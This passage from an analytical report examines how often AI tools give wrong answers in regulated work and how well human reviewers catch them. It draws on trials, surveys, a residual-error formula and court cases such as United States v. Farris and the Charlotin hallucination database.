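| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column seems to count only errors that a scientist had not already raised. Without the list, all ten scientists noticed when the tool had misunderstood their work, but only one noticed an invented citation, and only because the tool had got that scientist's name wrong. With the list, eight found invented citation details according to the published table, although the text names only five.

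The experts had read for meaning, their strength, and had overlooked author names and page numbers. A checklist takes almost no effort and seems to direct attention to such details. At the brokerage, reviewers might use one to check whether the linked policy is in force, covers this type of record, and has an appendix of exceptions.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the list, because the scientists were looking at the answers for a second time and Martin-Boyle and colleagues had no comparison group that took a second look without it. The table also counts people who noticed at least one error of a given type, so it doesn't give the share of errors they caught. Staff who go through the same list many times a day might start ticking boxes without checking the answers.

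### The person and the tool together

A firm may care less about the catch rate than about whether its staff do better work with the tool. In Duke's trial of Scout, people worked faster with the tool and about as accurately as without it. Across 200 cases, they averaged 6.0 minutes with Scout, including waiting time, and 9.7 minutes without it.

The effect on accuracy, scored from 0 to 10, was somewhere between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 0.6. Gao and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of up to half a point would be acceptable. Completeness improved by 0.8 points, a clearer gain. But an average score can hide rare but serious errors. Participants did only 100 cases with Scout, so if the tool led to such an error once in 200 cases, the trial would probably have missed it.

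Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, although the senior doctors did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. Roughly the opposite happened in the experiment on patient messages, where the doctors trusted drafts they should have corrected. Some doubt may help reviewers, but the Scout trial didn't test whether less confident participants checked more.

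A trial with law students compared two kinds of tool. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 students six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two tasks unaided, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool for legal sources, and two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which plans its response before writing it. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) gives these results from the first version of the paper:

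| Compared with unaided work | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8–15% | about 10–28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 |

Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professional tone, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the clearest gain came when students used o1-preview on a task about a single provided document. This pattern is a concern for regulated firms, because a clearer letter with the same number of errors may be harder to check.

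If every student finished every task, they produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, with one hallucination for every 85 pieces using Vincent AI and one for every 23 using o1-preview. These errors remained after the students had finished, so they reflect the students' checking as well as the tools. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI didn't add hallucinations to the students' work. There were only 14 hallucinations in total, so the difference between the tools could be due to chance. Both tools date from 2024.

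Adding a person doesn't always improve on the tool, either. *AI Consilium* describes an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not improve doctors' reasoning by a statistically significant amount, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination did not automatically outperform the AI alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In the dermatology study, the published rates imply that CORA was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three doctors had rated, while doctors who used it were right in 82.6% of all their decisions.

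These results come from written cases and exam questions, which contain all the information the tool needs. In practice, the person may have information that the tool lacks, such as the fact that the customer has sued.

### How many errors are left

If reviewers check some of a tool's answers and correct the errors they notice, the share of answers that are still wrong is

errors left = error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

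The hypothetical tool in the second section gave wrong answers to 7.5% of questions, or 75 out of 1,000. Suppose reviewers check 80% of its answers and catch half of the errors in them. They would see 60 of the 75 wrong answers and correct 30, so 45 of the 1,000 answers, or 4.5%, would still be wrong.

| Change from this starting point | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Reviewers check every answer | 3.75% |
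| Catch rate of one-third, as with the patient messages | 5.5% |
| Catch rate of 80% | 2.7% |
| Tool's error rate halved | 2.25% |
| Tool's error rate halved, and catch rate falls to 30% | 2.85% |

Checking every answer gives the reviewers 25% more work and lowers the share of wrong answers by only another 0.75 percentage points. Halving the tool's error rate lowers it far more, even if the reviewers then become less careful. If they stopped catching errors entirely, 3.75% of answers would be wrong, which is still fewer than before.

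The formula assumes that the reviewed answers are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. A firm can do better by choosing which answers to review. If the 30% it chose contained 70% of the errors, and reviewers still caught half of those, 4.9% of all answers would remain wrong. That is nearly as good as reviewing 80% at random, with less than half the work. Disagreement between two automatic checkers, as in the cardiology study, is one possible way to choose.

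Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, which the formula does not account for. In the example, they check 740 right answers. If they do this to 1% of them, they add about seven errors, and the share of wrong answers rises from 4.5% to 5.2%.

The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. Suppose 20 of the 75 wrong answers come from outdated policies, and reviewers who check everything catch 10% of these and 65% of the rest. The average catch rate is still about half, but 18 of the 37 remaining errors come from outdated policies, compared with 20 of 75 before review. Review removes the errors that are easy to see, so those that reach the records team will tend to look right even to someone who has opened the link.

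### What review costs and how to improve it

Two strong arguments for expert review hold even if reviewers miss many errors. First, a regulator or client needs a person who is accountable for the decision, and a tool can't fill that role. Second, experts know their field well enough to notice what an answer leaves out. In the development stage of the NASA study, a tool described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. The model's developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the expert pointed out that it omitted the main test, which had taught the team the most.

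Accountability alone doesn't find errors. An employee who is responsible for 200 answers a day and has thirty seconds for each has little chance to check them properly. Proper review takes time, which can use up what the tool saves. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and warn that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In an earlier study at NYU, drafts made replies about 7% faster, but reviewing and editing them might cancel out that saving of some 20 seconds (TechTarget, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*).

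Scout saved much more, probably because its users would otherwise have had to search long records. Review makes most sense for tasks like this, where finding an answer is slow but checking it is quick. The retention period is quick to check if the tool links to the exact clause, but not if the officer has to search the shared drive for exceptions, because then she is doing the whole job herself.

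Reviewers also need to keep the knowledge they use to notice errors, which they might lose if the tool does most of the work. The limited evidence on this is encouraging. In a later trial with about 100 law students, using AI at the start of a task didn't weaken their later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. However, the trial involved a single exercise, so it can't show the effects of using AI for years on the job.

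Adding a second reviewer can catch more errors but doubles the cost of review. In the experiment on patient messages, about 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. If two randomly chosen doctors from that group had checked the same draft separately, at least one would have caught the error nearly 60% of the time, compared with about a third for one doctor. The gain would shrink if the second reviewer could see that the first had approved the draft. A firm might reserve a second review for answers that could lead someone to destroy evidence or change a dose.

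Few firms know what share of wrong answers their reviewers catch, but they could measure it. A firm could tell reviewers that it will sometimes add a known wrong answer to their queue, then count how many they correct, and withdraw any they miss before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 50 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The firm should use real mistakes that experts have found in samples of old answers, including some based on outdated policies, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot.

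## Surveys, interviews and public incidents

Few organisations have published an error rate for a tool their own staff use. Researchers and software vendors have instead asked people how they test these tools, whether they check the output and whether mistakes have reached clients. Other mistakes have become public because a judge or another outsider found them.

### How companies test their tools

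For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had helped build retrieval systems at their companies. Ten worked mainly on question-answering tools, usually for searching internal documents. Only two worked close to the industries covered here, one in medicine and one in banking software.

The interviewees rated the importance of twelve requirements on a scale from 1 to 10. Data protection averaged 8.9, the quality of answers 8.7 and security 8.5, while ethics and bias came last at 5.6. All but one interviewee rated answer quality at least 8. The other gave it a 3 because the system was a small part of a larger process that could discard bad output. That works only if somebody can easily recognise bad output, and the compliance officer at the brokerage can't easily tell whether "four years" is correct.

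Eight of the 13 interviewees had people judge the answers, and two used automated methods. Most of the others relied on personal experience and had no defined measures. Five interviewees said that retrieval reduces hallucinations or makes answers more reliable, but only two of them described testing their system on a fixed set of questions. Three of the 13 tracked daily requests as a sign that staff accepted the tool, but requests could keep rising if nobody noticed the tool's wrong answers.

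Brehme and colleagues were surprised to find so little automated checking. They suggest that companies lack test questions for their own fields because these are expensive to write and soon go out of date. Because automatic checkers miss many errors, checking by hand is less of a problem than checking without fixed questions and a fixed definition of an error. A company that lacks these can't tell whether a new version is better than the old one. One interviewee had found that even slight changes to a system's instructions could badly disrupt its performance.

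One of the two automated methods would suit many firms. A company replacing one component of an existing process took old queries from its records, removed the personal details, and scored each new output as correct or incorrect. Old queries are closer to what staff ask than invented test questions are. A brokerage could do the same with questions its compliance department has already answered by email, after checking that the answers are still current.

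The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, so the figure of eight out of 13 is weak evidence about companies in general. The interviews took place in spring 2025, when 12 of the 13 systems were still in development or at the prototype stage. Companies may have started testing more carefully once large numbers of employees depended on the answers.

### What employees admit to

Estimates of AI adoption depend on what is counted. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more than 80% of financial services firms are adopting AI to some extent. A quarter of US brokerage firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI. The first figure covers AI of every kind, and the most mature use was in software engineering. Neither figure measures how many employees ask AI tools questions about rules or clients.

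The largest survey of employees' habits is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). It reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and over 32,000 of them were workers. Employees who used AI at work said how often they had done each of the following:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
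|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |

Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), like most summaries of the survey, reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. That figure includes the 24% who rarely do so, and even a single trivial lapse would count. The remaining 42% is a better guide to how many people do this habitually. However, the researchers warn that people may understate behaviour that makes them look careless, even in an anonymous survey.

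The question about mistakes is just as broad. The researchers think many of the mistakes came from incorrect or hallucinated output, but some may have come from employees misreading correct output. There is also no figure for how many mistakes the same people would have made without AI. In organisations that use AI, 58% of employees said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and only 10% said it had reduced it. A tool can improve most of a person's work and still cause an occasional mistake.

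These answers are mostly about general chatbots. Among employees who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 18% used systems built or customised for their organisation. Seventy percent used free public tools, compared with 42% who used tools from their employer. People could choose more than one answer. With a compliance tool that links to the firm's policies, employees might check answers more often because the source is one click away, or less often because their employer has approved the tool.

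The survey also suggests that bans don't stop people from using chatbots. Misuse such as uploading company information to public tools was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 33% where there was no policy. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since some questions were about breaking the organisation's own rules, and employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. Even so, a firm that monitors only its approved tool will miss any questions that employees type into chatbots on their phones.

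### What professionals believe has reached clients

In a more recent survey, announced by the software company Macabacus in September 2026, 62% of financial services professionals believed that an AI error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past 12 months. The announcement's headline, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), mentions only clients, but the figure could include errors that a managing director spotted before a meeting and no client ever saw.

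Many of the 62% were also guessing. According to the announcement, 46% said an error had "probably" got into finished work without anyone catching it. If this is 46% of all respondents, only 16% had firmer grounds for their answer. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reads it as 46% of the 62%, which would leave about 34% of all respondents with firmer grounds. He also reports that 38% were confident that no such error had occurred. Since 62% and 38% add up to 100%, the published results include nobody who said they didn't know, though most employees probably don't.

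Macabacus says it drew on a survey of its 75,000 users, but the announcement doesn't give the number who replied. People who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to reply. The company also sells software for checking financial models and documents, so it benefits if firms believe errors are getting through.

Even if every respondent was right, the result would say very little about how often the tools are wrong. Suppose each respondent knows about n pieces of work a year, and a share x of these go out with an AI error. The chance of at least one error in the year is

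1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

Setting this to 62% gives very different error rates, depending on n:

| Pieces of work a year | Share that would have to contain an error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7% |
| 200 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% |

The same 62% could therefore describe a firm where one in 21 presentations goes out with an error or a firm where one in 2,000 does. These would also be errors that remained after review. According to Randall, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client.

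The survey's comparison of junior and senior staff is more informative, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about hidden errors. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, but only 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Randall warns that errors could slip through when the people who produce the work are more confident than those who review it. But the senior staff's doubts could also make them check more carefully. The survey doesn't link either group's confidence to the errors that group caught.

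Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*. Reports of the survey disagree about whether internal audits caught AI errors in time. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached investors, other outsiders or the board. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, says the 26% refers to audits that found errors before they reached anyone outside. Compare the Cloud gives the same account as FM magazine, but only the original survey question could settle which is correct.

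In the same survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review. HR Dive reports that in a 2026 survey by the company Connext Global, 17% of US adults called workplace AI reliable without human oversight, and 37% said it was right without fixes most of the time. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because calling a tool reliable is a stricter test than being somewhat confident in it.

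### United States v. Farris

Public incidents have an advantage over surveys because someone has usually examined the faulty work. The best-documented case involving a specialist tool is *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on the conduct of a lawyer, Steven Howe. A lower court had appointed Howe, at public expense, to represent a man charged with drug offences, and the Sixth Circuit let him continue when the man appealed against his sentence. The appeal concerned extra punishment for leading others in the crime.

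Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI tool for lawyers, to create a first draft of the main brief. He then worked in the same file for six hours. He prepared the reply brief in the same way.

The judges found three quotations in the main brief that did not appear in the sources cited for them, or anywhere else they looked. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier decisions of the same court. It also misstated both decisions. It said the court had reversed the extra punishment in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had set the extra punishment aside over how to count the participants. The brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although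 he had admitted to being a director and supervisor.

Every case in these citations was real, so a check that only confirmed that the cases existed would have passed all of them, just as a check for working links would have at the brokerage. The court reserves the word "hallucinations" for invented cases, but it held that citing real ones did not excuse Howe. Under the broader definition in the first section, the false quotations are hallucinations too.

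Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft and accepted full responsibility. He said that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had not used it this way for an appeal before. His six hours of work on the draft don't show that he checked the cases, because he could have spent all of that time improving the argument. The doctors who edited faulty replies to patients similarly left the errors in.

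The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, although he had no disciplinary record in his 40-year career. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Citing the Stanford audit, the judges warned that lawyers need to understand the weaknesses even of tools from trusted legal providers.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Farris as an example of a legal retrieval tool hallucinating. The case shows that a lawyer can get false quotations from a specialist product released after the Stanford tests, but retrieval may not have been at fault. The staff member had uploaded court documents, and the opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel then retrieved the two decisions from Westlaw's database and misstated their contents, or generated text about them without retrieving them. Thomson Reuters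 was not a party to the case. LLRX offered to publish a response from the company, but its article contains none.

### Incidents with other tools

Similar failures have happened with web search and general AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises several English cases reported by the Guardian in November 2026. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian on an error by a public prosecutor. eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’* describes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government for about US$289,000.

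| User | Tool | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior crown prosecutor | AI answer in a web search, according to the Guardian | She cited a case that does not exist | Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" |
| Barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies | Generative AI | The barrister relied on an invented ruling by a real senior judge | The judge warned of the dangers of using AI without verification |
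| Police officer | Microsoft Copilot | The officer asked for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would secure the highest sentence | The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, and the officer's force took him or her off frontline duty |
| Deloitte Australia | Generative AI | The report misquoted a judge and listed references that do not exist | Deloitte refunded part of its fee |

Deloitte told the press that it had resolved the matter directly with the client. Other firms can't learn from that statement which of Deloitte's checks failed. Australian senator Barbara Pocock said a first-year university student would be in deep trouble for such mistakes.

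The prosecutor, the barrister and Deloitte all gave references that someone could have exposed in minutes by trying to look them up. Their errors were easier to catch than Howe's, which someone could find only by reading a real decision. All of these people were experts or worked with experts, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the main problem.

The prosecutor's case is also hard to classify as involving either a chatbot or a retrieval tool. An AI answer in a web search is a form of retrieval because it usually draws on pages the search has found, but those pages come from the open web, and nobody has approved them. A user may also not think of reading the answer as using AI, since it appears where she expects ordinary search results, and a firm's rules about chatbots might not stop her from copying it.

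A police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in a grievous bodily harm case and asked it to write her statement. The published account doesn't identify any invented fact. The judges objected to a police officer preparing a witness statement in this way, a misuse of AI that would have been wrong even if every sentence had matched the transcript. The offender's challenge to his four-year sentence failed.

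### What the count of court cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly false citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The count rose from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The database grew by nearly three cases a day in that period and has grown by about five a day since.

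eDiscovery Today considers whether people have just got better at finding such cases. It doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opponents mostly check the filings in front of them, and they have little reason to reread briefs from a lawsuit that ended two years ago. Better detection would therefore add mostly new cases. The number of people using AI to write court filings has probably grown as well. The count could keep rising while the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations falls.

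The count also depends on what the database includes. Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. He does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court, and a false citation that no judge mentions in a decision will not appear.

British figures vary for the same reason. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales for 2026, as Bot Mutiny reports. The Bureau searched only published judgments from one year and part of the UK. It also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems, so its total includes the police officer's statement, in which nobody had identified a hallucination.

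Many of the people in these counts are not professionals. The Guardian found that most of the year's AI errors in British courts came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. They have no firm to give them a tool or review their work. A bank or law firm that used the total of 2,184 to measure its own risk would be counting many people unlike its staff.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people caught with hallucinations in court documents had most often used chatbots. This fits the evidence that retrieval reduces errors, but it would also happen if chatbots and specialist tools were equally unreliable and chatbots were used for more filings. Specialist tools may also produce fewer invented cases and more errors like those in Farris, which fewer people would notice.

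Courts are unusually good at exposing errors because opposing parties have a reason to check every citation, judges can look up the sources, and the result is often a public document with names in it. In Farris, the first clue was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", but the judges would probably have found the false quotations anyway because they read the cases. A report written for a government also has readers outside the firm who may check its references.

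Outsiders do not read most of the AI answers used inside a regulated firm. Suppose that 1,000 errors in court filings and 1,000 errors in banks' internal advice have escaped internal checks. If outsiders find and publish 20% of the court errors and 0.1% of the bank errors, the public will hear of 200 errors by lawyers and one by a bank. Lawyers would seem far more careless than bankers, although both groups missed the same number of errors.

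The brokerage's mistake would be especially hard to discover because no sign of it would remain once the records team had destroyed the complaint file after four years. The firm might learn of the error only if the customer's lawyer or a FINRA examiner asked for the file.
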